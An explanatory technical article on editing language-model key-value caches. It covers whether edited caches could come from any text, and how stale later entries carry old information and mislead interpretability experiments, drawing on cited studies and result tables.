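# Edited key-value caches that no text could produce, and how they mislead experiments on language models

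## What is in a key-value cache, and how is it edited?

A key-value cache is the record that a language model keeps of the text it has already processed. For each piece of text, the cache holds two kinds of vector, keys and values, in every layer of the network, and the model uses them whenever it processes new text. Engineers store these vectors to save computation. Researchers who study how models work internally also change the stored vectors to see how the model's later output changes.

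### From text to stored vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long vector and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms each token's vector on its own.

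Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at each position in the text accumulates contributions from layer to layer. This running vector is called the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) writes the attention step as Z + Attn(Norm(Z)), where attention takes a rescaled copy of the residual stream Z as input and the layer adds the result back to Z. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

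Attention in these models is causal, which means that a token can draw on itself and on earlier tokens but never on later ones. Let h be the residual stream at some position as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies the rescaled h by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

q = W_Q · norm(h),  k = W_K · norm(h),  v = W_V · norm(h)

The attention output at position t is then a weighted sum of the values at positions 1 to t:

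o_t = Σ_{j≤t} a_tj · v_j,  where a_tj = exp(q_t · k_j / √d) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(q_t · k_i / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key vector. The scaled dot product q_t · k_j / √d is the attention logit, and the softmax (the fraction on the right) turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one. So a token's key determines how much weight a later query gives the token, and its value determines what the token contributes at that weight. Most recent models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

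A layer runs several of these computations side by side, and each one is called a "head". In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key-value head, which makes the cache smaller. In Mistral-7B, for instance, four query heads share each key-value head, so changing one stored key affects all four.

*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that, in this formula, the output at position t depends on only the current query but on the keys and values of every token so far. The model therefore stores the keys and values and discards the queries. It fills the cache during prefill, the forward pass over the prompt, and then adds to it as it generates each token. Here, a cache entry means the key and value vectors for one token at one layer, across all of that layer's key-value heads. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, so each token has 126 entries.

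Commercial "prompt caching" is a service built on the key-value cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that the provider keeps the cache from one request and reuses it when another request begins with the same text. Some models have no per-token cache. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, lists recurrent designs such as RWKV and Mamba in this group. DeepSeek's models are an intermediate case, since they store one compressed vector per token and reconstruct the keys and values from it.

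### Why caching is exact

Cached keys and values can be reused as the text grows because causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. For example, when a question follows a passage of facts, the first-layer key and value of each passage token depend only on the token and its position. Attention at that layer then mixes in information only from earlier tokens, all of which belong to the passage, so each passage token enters the second layer with the same vector whether or not a question follows. The same reasoning applies at every later layer.

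An entry therefore depends only on its prefix, meaning the tokens up to and including its position. A model computes the same entries for the passage whether it processes the passage alone or with the question after it.

Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, gives this proof and checks it on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. Qwen3-8B answered each of 500 questions twice, once with two retrieved paragraphs as text in the prompt and once with a cache computed beforehand from the same text. All 500 pairs of outputs matched byte for byte, with 326 questions answered correctly. The outputs also matched on a further 200 questions with Llama-3.1-8B.

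The match depends on using exactly the same tokens. When Pustovit built the cache from the bare paragraphs, without the special markers that normally surround a system message, Qwen's accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.2%. The drop is consistent with the proof because the markers are also tokens, and the cache built without them belonged to a different text.

The equality holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, explains how the rounding can differ. Suppose the attention code adds up terms in blocks of 32, with 80 tokens already in the cache and 48 new ones. The code needs three blocks plus two if it handles the two groups separately, but only four if it handles all 128 tokens together. The terms are then grouped differently in the sums, so the rounding differs.

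Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, measured the effect by generating text with and without a cache on three models. The chosen token differed 1.0% to 1.2% of the time in 16-bit arithmetic and never in 32-bit arithmetic. Even a low rate matters over a long output. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared caches built in one pass with caches built token by token from the same text, and the continuations differed in 166 of 200 comparisons. An experimenter who edits a cache therefore needs to compare it with an unedited one built by the same procedure.

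### The kinds of edit

An example from Li helps distinguish the edits. A model handles customer service for a shop. Its prompt contains the rule "cancel an order only if its status is pending", then a line that gives the order's status as "pending", and then a customer's request to cancel. The model should cancel the order. If the status line said "shipped", the model should deny the request. The order ships after the model has filled its cache from the text that says "pending".

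The most obvious edit is to overwrite the entries for the status. Li runs the model on the new value and writes the resulting keys and values over the old ones in every layer, but only at that position. This takes little compute because the value is short. In one of Li's test prompts, where the changeable field is the user's account role, the value is two of about 958 tokens. The replacement doesn't have to come from a real input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe two common ways of knocking out an internal state, which are to replace it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. They consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning to the model.

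A transplant copies entries from one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. In the order example, a researcher could take the entries for the line break after the status from a run on the "shipped" prompt and copy them into a run whose prompt still has the status "pending". If the model now denies the request, those entries carried enough information to change the decision.

This is a form of activation patching, which means saving internal states from a run on one input and writing them into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two runs "source" and "destination", and give the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The prompts share the same language and grammar, so a patch that changes the answer must have carried information about the landmark. Zeroing out the same state would disturb information about the language, grammar and landmark together.

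*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) applied the method to filler tokens, in this case meaningless dots placed before the answer to an addition problem. It used 500 pairs of problems that shared one number and differed in the other, and transplanted only the cache entries at the dots. With 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from about 96th place to about 11th in the recipient's ranking of possible answers. The recipient gave the donor's answer 13% of the time. The entries at the dots clearly carried information that the model used, but usually not enough to override the recipient's own question, which was still in the cache.

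The donor and recipient can also be different models. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) moves caches between a base model and a fine-tuned version of it to test whether behavior learned in fine-tuning reaches new tokens through the cache. The transplant starts at zero tokens and grows one token at a time until it covers the whole sequence.

A researcher can also add a vector to an entry instead of replacing it. For the order, they could collect many pairs of prompts that differ only in "shipped" versus "pending", average the difference between their entries, and add that average to the stored entry. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) did this in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, using prompts with and without worked reasoning. After prefill, they added the average difference to the keys and values at a single position in all layers. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of school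 science questions rose from 74.3% to 79.3%. Pustovit makes a similar edit to the values alone, after finding that the same arithmetic on keys wrecked the model's output.

Deleting an entry removes it from the softmax. Serving systems do this to save memory. For example, *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) describes a system that scores the stored tokens and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. Experimenters more often mask an entry, which leaves it in memory but sets its attention logit to minus infinity, so its weight becomes zero. If the entry for "pending" had weight a, deleting or masking it multiplies every other weight in that softmax by 1/(1 − a). Overwriting the key with zeros sets the logit to 0 instead. Since exp(0) = 1, the entry stays in the sum and may even gain weight.

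Splicing inserts the entries for a whole passage that the model processed elsewhere. The shop might process its cancellation policy once and insert the entries into every customer's conversation, after correcting the keys for their new position. *KVBoost* (Unnikrishnan, 2026) reuses text this way in chunks of 128 tokens. On 1,000 questions about code, the average wait for the first output token fell from 639 to 142 milliseconds with no loss of accuracy. The system also recomputes some of the entries, because tokens in a reused chunk attended to the text before them in the old prompt rather than the new one.

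The last method changes the cache indirectly. In a steered prefill, the researcher adds a vector to the residual stream while the model fills the cache, and removes it before asking the model anything. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a vector for a concept such as "bread" or "death" to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer model during the first turn of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked in the next turn whether the model detected an injected thought. In the order example, a researcher would add a "shipped" direction while the model processes the word "pending", remove it, and then ask for a decision.

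The effects of steered prefill spread further than those of adding a vector to finished entries. The steered layers compute their keys and values from a residual stream that already contains the vector, later tokens attend to those altered keys and values, and the layers above take the result as input. Belitsky and colleagues point out that their own method changes finished entries, which pass through no further layers, so a change to one cannot compound from layer to layer.

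### Why researchers edit the cache

These experiments are appealing because, in a transformer, the cache is the only route by which earlier internal states can affect later tokens. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) notes that attention is the only operation in which one token's vector affects another's, and attention to earlier tokens uses only their keys and values. As a result, the cache and the next token fully determine the model's next prediction, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states formally.

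Information can also travel through the text, since a word the model writes reflects its state at the time. Researchers prevent this by fixing the text in advance. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrote both sides of the first turn themselves, so the steering could not affect the wording.

Editing an entry while keeping the text fixed looks like a direct test of what later tokens read. The output should change if the model was using that entry and stay the same if it wasn't. By this reasoning, overwriting the entries for "pending" with entries for "shipped" should show whether the decision depends on the order's status.

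Contrary to what the test assumes, the entries after the status can depend on it. When the model first processed the prompt, every token after the status line could attend to "pending", and whatever information those tokens drew from it entered their residual streams. From the second layer upward, the model computed their keys and values from those streams. *KV Cache Invalidation*, a blog post, explains that changing one token in the middle of a conversation makes every later entry stale, which is why chat services rarely edit earlier messages. Li found that when the field changes, the entries before it differ by exactly 0.0. Entries at a single position also depend on earlier layers, because the model computes a token's key at layer 10 from a residual stream to which layer 9 has contributed. Overwriting the status changes only part of the cache, and the rest still comes from a prompt in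 which the order was pending.

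## Could any text have produced an edited cache?

After the overwrite in the order example, the cache holds entries for "shipped" at the status line and entries computed from "pending" everywhere after it. Neither prompt produces that cache. Some third prompt might, perhaps one that nobody would write, and then the experiment would at least test the model in a state that some text can produce. A cache is reachable if the unmodified model would compute it from some sequence of tokens. Almost no edited cache is reachable, although that alone doesn't make an experiment wrong.

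### Counting the possibilities

Once the prefix is fixed, the entries at the next position depend only on the next token. They can therefore take at most as many values as the vocabulary has tokens, which is about 150,000 for the Qwen2.5 models.

Edits can set a token's entries to far more values than those. The model in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, which derives from Qwen2.5-14B, has 48 layers with eight key-value heads each, and every key or value vector in a head has 128 numbers. The entries for one token therefore contain 48 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 98,304 numbers, where the 2 is for the key and the value. We can treat these entries as one point in a space with 98,304 dimensions. The text so far allows only about 150,000 points in that space. Adding a vector to the entries moves them off one of these points, and they land on another only if the vector is exactly the difference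 between the two.

Varying the earlier text can produce more settings of a token's cache entries, but still only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. There are about 10^25,880 texts of 5,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, one token's entries have about 10^473,480 possible settings, so texts of that length can produce at most one in 10^447,600 of them.

Counting shows that reachable points are rare, but it can't show that a particular edit produces an unreachable one, because experimenters derive their vectors from the model's own states rather than choosing them at random. For example, if we subtract the status entry on the "pending" prompt from the status entry on the "shipped" prompt and add the difference to the "pending" entry, we get exactly the "shipped" entry. To rule out such coincidences in general, we need to know how the states for different texts are related.

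### Different texts leave different states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts always give different residual streams at the last token after the final layer.

The proof starts with two different prompts, s and s′. Write r(s; θ) for the final state that a model with parameters θ computes from s, and define

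h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide (give the same state) wherever h is zero. Every operation in the model is real-analytic, meaning that near any point it equals its Taylor series around that point. So h is real-analytic too, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve in a plane has no area.

Ruling out "zero everywhere" requires only one setting of the parameters at which the prompts give different states. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, they switch off all the layers and give the two last tokens, or the two last positions, different starting vectors. If the prompts differ only in earlier tokens, they set one attention head to attend to the first position where the prompts differ and copy its content to the last position.

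A model with randomly chosen parameters therefore has probability zero of giving s and s′ the same representation. The number of prompts up to a given length is finite, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Training doesn't change this, because a step of gradient descent can't map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume, outside a set of exceptional points that also has zero volume. "Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the starting parameters, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result for any particular downloaded model.

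Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer. At each layer, either some pair of prompts has the same representation under every choice of parameters, or almost every choice of parameters gives all the prompts different representations.

In some models, texts that repeat a single token collide whatever the parameters are. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues assumes that the model adds a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, which models with RoPE don't do. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that in such a model, all positions in a text of one repeated token stay identical in every layer. They start with the same vector, and attention takes a weighted average of identical values, which leaves them unchanged. As a result, "no no" and "no no no" end in the same state. *Attention Needs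 to Focus* (2026) measured this kind of input in Qwen3-4B and found that the sizes and variances of the keys, values and residual streams were nearly uniform across positions. Many models put a special marker at the start of every text, which makes the final states differ because the marker's share of the attention shrinks as the text grows.

Searches of trained models have found no other collisions at ordinary precision. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts in each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001.

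Distinct states can be very close. The nearest neighbors were usually snippets of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) describes the same effect more generally. As a text grows, its states become more like those for the same text with its last token repeated.

Coarse rounding can give different texts the same internal state. Von Strauss found no such collisions in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with internal states rounded to 8 bits, but found a few at 4 bits. Rounding must also cause collisions among long enough texts. There are more texts of 92,000 tokens than combinations of 16-bit values for the 98,304 numbers above, so some of those texts must share a combination.

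### Recovering the text from the states

If each state belongs to one text, it should be possible to recover the text from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which takes as input the residual stream at every position of one layer. At the first position, it runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It keeps that token and does the same at the next position. Since the prefix is already known at each step, SipIt tries each token in the vocabulary at most once per position.

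In practice it tries far fewer, because it uses gradients to guess which tokens are promising. On versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered every token after trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary on average. On GPT-2 Small it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly, including ten that were random strings of tokens.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, ran the released code with GPT-2 on 100 prompts of their own and also recovered all of them. They also built a slower variant, which sometimes picks a wrong token. When the variant recovered a whole prompt correctly, the accumulated mismatch between the recomputed and observed states stayed near 10^−11. After a wrong token, it was about ten orders of magnitude larger. At full precision, then, it is easy to tell whether a text produced a set of states.

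### Steered states match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, used these results to ask whether any prompt could reproduce a steered state. In their setup, the experimenter picks a layer and adds a vector v, scaled by a number λ, to the residual stream at every position:

r̃_i = F(r̃_1, …, r̃_{i−1}, s_i) + λv

Here F is the model's own computation of the state at position i from the earlier states and the current token s_i. The earlier states already contain the vector, so its effects build up along the text. The same happens in a steered prefill while the cache is being filled.

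Mishra and colleagues prove three theorems with the method described above. They write the distance between a steered state and a natural one as a real-analytic function and find parameters at which it isn't zero. The simplest theorem is that a randomly drawn vector has probability zero of moving a state onto one that any prompt produces.

Experimenters rarely use random vectors, so another theorem covers the usual method, in which v is the average state over one group of prompts minus the average over a contrasting group. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each group, which rules out the coincidence in the order example, where adding the difference between two prompts' states to one state gives exactly the other. The theorem also assumes that the prompts vary in length and don't all have the same token at any position. Under these conditions, the steered state almost surely matches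 no prompt.

The remaining theorem covers the case most favorable to a match, where the experimenter chooses v so that the steered state at one position equals the state some other prompt produces. Even then, the match almost surely fails at the next position, because the steering adds the same v there and a second match would need a different shift. A prompt could reproduce the whole steered run only if the same v also happened to produce a match at every later token.

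They also tested the claim with SipIt on three small chat models, one from each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used two steering vectors, one that suppresses refusals and one that changes the model's persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the original prompts from the unsteered states. From the steered states it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary came close to reproducing the state.

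The researchers then made the algorithm take the nearest token at each position anyway. This usually returned the original prompt exactly, and otherwise got only a few positions wrong. When they ran the model on the reconstructed prompts without steering, it behaved normally. Stronger steering moved the states further from those of the original prompt but no closer to those of any other text. The steered states were therefore displaced versions of the original states, not the states of some unusual prompt the researchers had overlooked.

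SipIt only considers prompts of the same length as the original, and nobody can search all prompts. To try longer ones, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of the steered behavior before the question, but the resulting states moved further from the steered ones. The theorems assume exact arithmetic, although the inversion test gave the same result on a 4-bit version of the Llama model. The theorems also don't rule out a prompt that comes close to a steered state without matching it, which matters more to an experimenter than an exact match does.

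### Transplants imply two texts at once

The work on steering doesn't cover transplants, but injectivity has a consequence for them. This consequence is an inference, because the theorems concern the residual stream and not the keys and values computed from it. But keys and values are also real-analytic functions of the parameters, so the same kind of proof should apply to them.

Suppose that each entry above the first layer could have come from only one prefix. In the line-break transplant from the order example, the copied entries came from a prefix that contains "shipped", and the recipient's entries just before them came from one that contains "pending" in the same position. No text can have both words at one position, so no text could have produced the combined cache.

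A simpler argument gives the same result without a theorem about deep layers. A first-layer entry depends only on its token and position. So unless two tokens share the same first-layer keys and values, the first-layer entries identify the whole text, and the text determines every other entry in the cache. To check whether a cache is reachable, one could recover the text from the first layer, run the model on it and compare the two caches.

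The line-break transplant fails this check. The line break is the same token at the same position in both runs, so the "pending" prompt can still be read from the first layer, but the copied entries in the higher layers don't match it. The steered prefill in the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also fails. They steered from layer 21 upward, so the conversation as written could still be read from the lower layers, but the entries above no longer matched it.

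Some edits pass:

- **Replacing the complete cache.** If the researcher copies every entry at every layer, the recipient simply has the donor's cache, which the donor's text produced.
- **Cutting off the end.** Since entries depend only on their prefix, removing everything after some position leaves the cache of a shorter text.
- **Overwriting a value, up to that value.** When Li writes the entries for a new status over the old ones, they come from a run with the same text before the status. The cache is therefore reachable up to and including the new status, and it stops being reachable at the next token. If the researcher recomputes everything after the status, the result is the ordinary cache of the "shipped" prompt.
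- **Mixing entries in a one-layer model.** Each entry in such a model depends on its own token and position alone, so any combination of donors corresponds to some text, provided that each entry keeps its position. An experiment on a one-layer toy model can't reveal the problem with transplants at all.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

Researchers often call edited states off-distribution, meaning that they are unlike the states the model has on ordinary text. The term can refer to three different claims, each of which needs different evidence.

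The exact claim, that no text produces the cache, is either true or false, and for most edits the arguments above show which.

The statistical claim is that the edited cache lies far from the caches that ordinary text produces. This claim is a matter of degree, and it means little until the researcher has chosen a measure of distance and a sample of ordinary text. For example, they could compare the size of an edit with the typical distance between states that ordinary text produces at the same layer.

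The functional claim is that the model processes the edited cache differently from natural ones, for instance by using a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary text. To support this claim, the researcher has to examine the edit's effects on later layers and tokens. Even if the researcher finds a difference, it may not affect their conclusion.

The exact claim doesn't imply the statistical one. Suppose a researcher adds one millionth to a single number in one stored value above the first layer. The first layer still identifies the original text, and that text produces a slightly different value, so no text produces the edited cache. But the edit is far too small to make the cache unusual. Similarly, Nikolaou and colleagues prove that the SipIt algorithm still recovers the right text from a disturbed residual stream as long as the disturbance at each position is less than half the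 smallest distance between the states for any two candidate tokens. A state that no text produces can therefore still be closer to the original text's state than to any other text's.

A reachable cache can also be statistically strange. *Attention Needs to Focus* found that, on ordinary text, the first token in Qwen3-4B has much less variance in its value vectors and residual stream than its neighbors do. On repeated tokens, every position looks like a first token. A test calibrated on ordinary prose would flag the cache from repeated tokens as abnormal, even though a real text produced it.

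The functional claim is also separate, because the size of an edit doesn't determine its effect on the output. A small edit could change a close decision, and a large one could leave the output unchanged if no later token attends to the edited entry.

### Two caches from the same text

Rounding differences show why the exact claim is a poor guide to what the model will do. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* ran a model in 16-bit arithmetic and found that 166 of 200 continuations differed between caches built in one pass and caches built token by token. Repeating either procedure reproduced its own cache exactly, but the two procedures never produced the same cache. The caches typically differed by 1.2% of their overall magnitude.

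The same 200 texts in 32-bit arithmetic gave a typical difference of 0.0004%. The caches still never matched exactly, yet all 200 continuations did.

| | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Caches that matched exactly | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Median relative difference between caches | 0.012 | 0.000004 |
| Continuations that differed | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Final answers that differed | 49 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
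| Correct answers, token by token / one pass | 93 / 95 | 92 / 92 |

Any practical test for reachability has to allow for rounding. If a cache had to match one built token by token bit for bit, the one-pass cache would almost certainly count as unreachable, even though it comes from ordinary text through a routine procedure. The researcher has to decide how much difference to allow, and a natural starting point is the difference between two unedited caches of the same text, one built each way.

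The 16-bit results also show that a changed output is weak evidence for the functional claim. The two caches always led to the same next token, the continuations first differed a median of 88 tokens later, and accuracy was nearly the same. Two candidate tokens were probably almost tied at some point, and rounding changed which one ranked higher, so the texts differed from there on even though the model was working normally in both cases.

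To confirm that the cache carried the difference, the study transplanted complete caches between the two procedures, in both directions, on 24 questions where they had led to different continuations. It replaced the keys and values in all 48 layers and left the recipient's tokens, positions and next-token prediction unchanged. The continuation followed the donor cache every time. Because those questions had been selected for diverging, the study repeated the test on a later version of the model with 48 questions chosen without regard to the outcome. The two procedures diverged on 43 of them, and the continuation again followed the donor in every case.

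Copying a cache could itself disturb the model. The study checked for this by also making transplants on questions where both procedures already gave the same continuation. Damage from copying might have produced a different continuation, but none appeared in eight cases on the first model or five on the later one. Because these samples are small, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of such disturbances extend to 32% and 43%. The control also used only complete caches, each produced by a real text, so it would not detect a disturbance caused by mixing entries from two texts.

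## What happens when later positions still hold the old information?

When a researcher overwrites only the status in the order example, the entries after it are stale because they still reflect "pending". In Li's experiments, a model that answers immediately usually cancels the order, as if nobody had edited the cache.

### How the old value spreads

From the second layer upward, the line break just after the status can hold information about the status, so the tokens of the customer's request can get the status from the status line or the line break. If they also combine it with the cancellation rule, their entries may represent something like "this order can be canceled" rather than the word "pending".

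*MEMENTO* (2026) shows that a cache entry can hold information about earlier text as well as its own token. The study used models fine-tuned to reason in blocks and write a short summary after each block, after which later tokens can no longer attend to the block. The researchers planted a random five-digit passcode in one block and trained a classifier to predict the digits from later cache entries. The summary's text had nothing to do with the passcode, yet the classifier got each digit right 60% to 70% of the time from the summary's entries, against 10% for guessing. On Qwen3-8B, it was still right 26.7% of the time from the entries of the next summary, whose tokens could not attend to the block at all. That signal was almost absent in the fourth layer and strongest in the last, as we would expect if information moves up through the layers as it passes from token to token.

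The model also uses this extra content. When the researchers kept the summaries word for word but recomputed their entries without the blocks, accuracy on 30 competition math problems fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

A passage can therefore affect a later token by two routes, as *KVEraser* explains (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different Li from the order example). The later token can attend to the passage's own entries, or to the entries of tokens in between that had already attended to the passage. Overwriting the status changes only the information that arrives by the first route. To change both, the researcher has to rerun the model on every token after the edit, which is called suffix recomputation.

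### Four caches from one prompt

Li measured the two routes with prompts that contain a rule and a changeable field. In one of them, the model is a support agent and the field gives the user's account role. The rule says that a verified administrator's requests go ahead as normal, while a suspended user's must go to a human team. Thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a request for a $40 refund follow. Li changes the role from administrator to suspended user and compares four caches at the position where the model answers:

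- The stale cache comes from the prompt with the old value.
- The field-only cache has new entries for the field and old entries everywhere after it.
- The full-downstream cache has new entries for the field and recomputed entries for every later token.
- The clean cache comes from an ordinary prefill of the prompt with the new value.

Recovery is the share of the change from stale to clean that an edited cache reproduces. If m measures how strongly the model favors the new decision, for instance as the difference between two logits, then

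recovery = (m_edited − m_stale) / (m_clean − m_stale)

A recovery of 0 means the model behaves as it did before the edit, and 1 means it behaves as if it had read the new value from the start. The score can fall outside that range. If m were −4 for the stale cache and +4 for the clean one, an edit that moved m to −4.22 would score −0.028.

That is the score of the field-only edit on Llama-3.1-8B. The same edit scored 0.005 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.137 on Mistral-7B. Full suffix recomputation necessarily scored 1.0 on every model, because it produces the ordinary cache of the new prompt. That score confirms that the code works and that the field matters to the decision. The finding is that, by contrast, replacing only the field's own entries did almost nothing on two of the three models.

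### Where the decision comes from

Li transplanted later positions one at a time from the new prompt's cache and ranked them by their effect. Many of the highest-ranked were punctuation at the end of a rule or words in the final instruction. Transplanting the top eight together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision on two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, while eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. The top eight were bound to beat random positions because they were chosen for their effect. The more informative result is that so few positions, in a prompt of many hundreds of tokens, recovered most of the decision.

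The contrast was weaker in the replication on Gemma-2 and Mistral, which used the task of canceling or denying an order. The selected positions recovered about 0.95, but the random ones recovered about half. On that task, the information seems to be spread so widely that almost any handful of later entries contains a good part of it.

| Recovery after transplanting | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
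|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight selected later positions | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Eight random later positions | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Only the changed word of the rule | −0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 | 0.00 | 0.001 |
| Entries after the changed word | 1.004 | 1.009 | 0.998 | 1.0 | 0.995 |

The last two rows come from a different test, designed to check whether the later entries merely repeat the field. Li kept the field identical and changed one word in the rule so that it applied to the other account role, which flipped the correct action. Transplanting the entries that follow the changed word reproduced the whole flip, while transplanting the entries for the word itself reproduced none of it. A copy of the field can't explain this, because both prompts have the same field.

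Later tokens might instead have stored a copy of the changed word in the rule, which the model compared with the field only when choosing an action. Li has some evidence against this from prompts that combine each of two field values with each of two versions of the rule, so that neither word alone predicts the correct action. The average difference between the states for the two actions therefore gives a direction that represents the action. Transferring only that component at a single later position recovered 0.22 of the decision on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect was smaller on Gemma-2 (0.10) and Mistral (0.07) and close to zero on Qwen3-8B, so the evidence that the entries store a finished conclusion is good but incomplete.

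The timing also fits. In the Qwen and Llama models, a classifier could read the correct action from a later punctuation mark about a third of the way through the layers, while the answer at the final position settled only about three quarters of the way through. The information was therefore available in the cache roughly twelve layers earlier.

### When the later entries contradict the field

Li calls the later entries "notes" and tested what a false note does. Starting from a consistent cache, Li left the field and everything before it unchanged and replaced the later entries with ones from a run that reached the opposite conclusion. The decision followed the planted entries, with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02 on the Qwen and Llama models and 0.98 to 1.0 on Gemma-2 and Mistral. On the first three, planting entries at only the top eight positions flipped the decision in most cases.

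This shows that the later entries can determine the decision on their own, but not how much the field normally contributes, although Li puts its share at under 1%. In a natural cache the field and the later entries agree, because the model computed the later entries from a text that contains the field. The test makes them disagree in a way no text could and measures which one the decision follows.

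One model might never attend to the field when it answers, while another might attend to it only when the later entries don't determine the answer. Editing only the field would change neither model's answer, and both would answer according to a false note. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to remove the information from the later entries, for instance by masking them, and test whether the answer then depends on the field.

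The false-note test is also not fully independent of the field-only edit. If the planted entries come from a prompt with the other field value and cover every later position, the two tests are the same experiment with the values swapped. In both, the field holds one value and every later entry was computed from the other.

### Reasoning makes the model read the field again

The model can still use the field's cache entries even when they don't affect its direct answer. On Qwen3-8B, the same field-only edit recovered the decision completely (1.00) when the model wrote out a chain of thought before answering, and not at all (0.00) when it answered immediately.

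The difference comes from the tokens that the model generates after the edit. The model computes their entries from the edited cache, and some of them attend to the field directly. Once the reasoning has stated the new account role, every later token can also attend to it there. In one recorded run, the model needed 926 tokens of reasoning to reach the right action from the edited cache but only 249 from a clean one. Li concludes that the edit saves computation during prefill but adds part of it back during the reasoning.

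Even with reasoning, the edit works better on some models than on others. When Li changed a fact in a stored user profile, the edit led to the correct decision 92% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B and 98% to 100% of the time on three larger Qwen3 models. On Llama-3.1-8B, it did worse than appending a line of text that announced the change. Appending such a line is generally more reliable. On eight tasks where Qwen3-8B answered without reasoning, an appended correction always produced the correct action, while editing only the field never did. The correction also avoids the mismatch, because the cache comes from ordinary text that states the old value and then updates it.

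### Where the field's own entries still count

When the model only had to repeat an attribute nearly word for word, the field-only edit recovered between 0.25 and 0.63, because answering required no conclusion and a query could fetch the value directly from the field. Recovery fell back to between −0.012 and 0.054 when the question required two steps or the facts were worded conversationally.

Llama-3.1-70B is a larger exception. Li processed a user profile separately, inserted its cache entries shortly before the question, and then edited a field inside it. Editing only the field recovered 0.55 of the decision. Recovery rose to 0.84 when Li also recomputed the 16 most influential later tokens, and to 0.94 when Li recomputed all of them. With chain of thought, recovery was about 0.98 however many tokens Li recomputed. Li attributes the rise from 0.55 to the same mechanism, and later entries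 clearly held some of the old information. But more than half of the effect came through the field itself, unlike the near-zero scores above. The placement may explain part of this difference, because a profile just before the question leaves few later tokens to absorb its contents. Insertion alone can't explain it, since a field inside an inserted policy document scored only about 0.05 on two smaller models.

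### Evidence from other tasks

Li's main tasks use synthetic, templated prompts in which one field determines one action, and some tests used as few as 12 or 18 prompts. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 600 more varied cases from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that require several linked facts. In one case, the text first names Mike Mignola as the creator of the character Abe Sapien and later changes the creator to Andrew Stanton. This changes the answer to "who employs the creator?" from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

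The researchers masked the outdated record so that no later token could attend to it. They then either kept the cache entries after it or recomputed them with the record still masked.

| Correct answers | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the earlier facts, later entries kept | 74.0% | 80.2% | 82.3% |
| About the earlier facts, later entries recomputed | 32.7% | 60.3% | 44.8% |
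| About the current facts, later entries kept | 86.3% | 66.3% | 84.2% |
| About the current facts, later entries recomputed | 93.7% | 69.7% | 95.7% |

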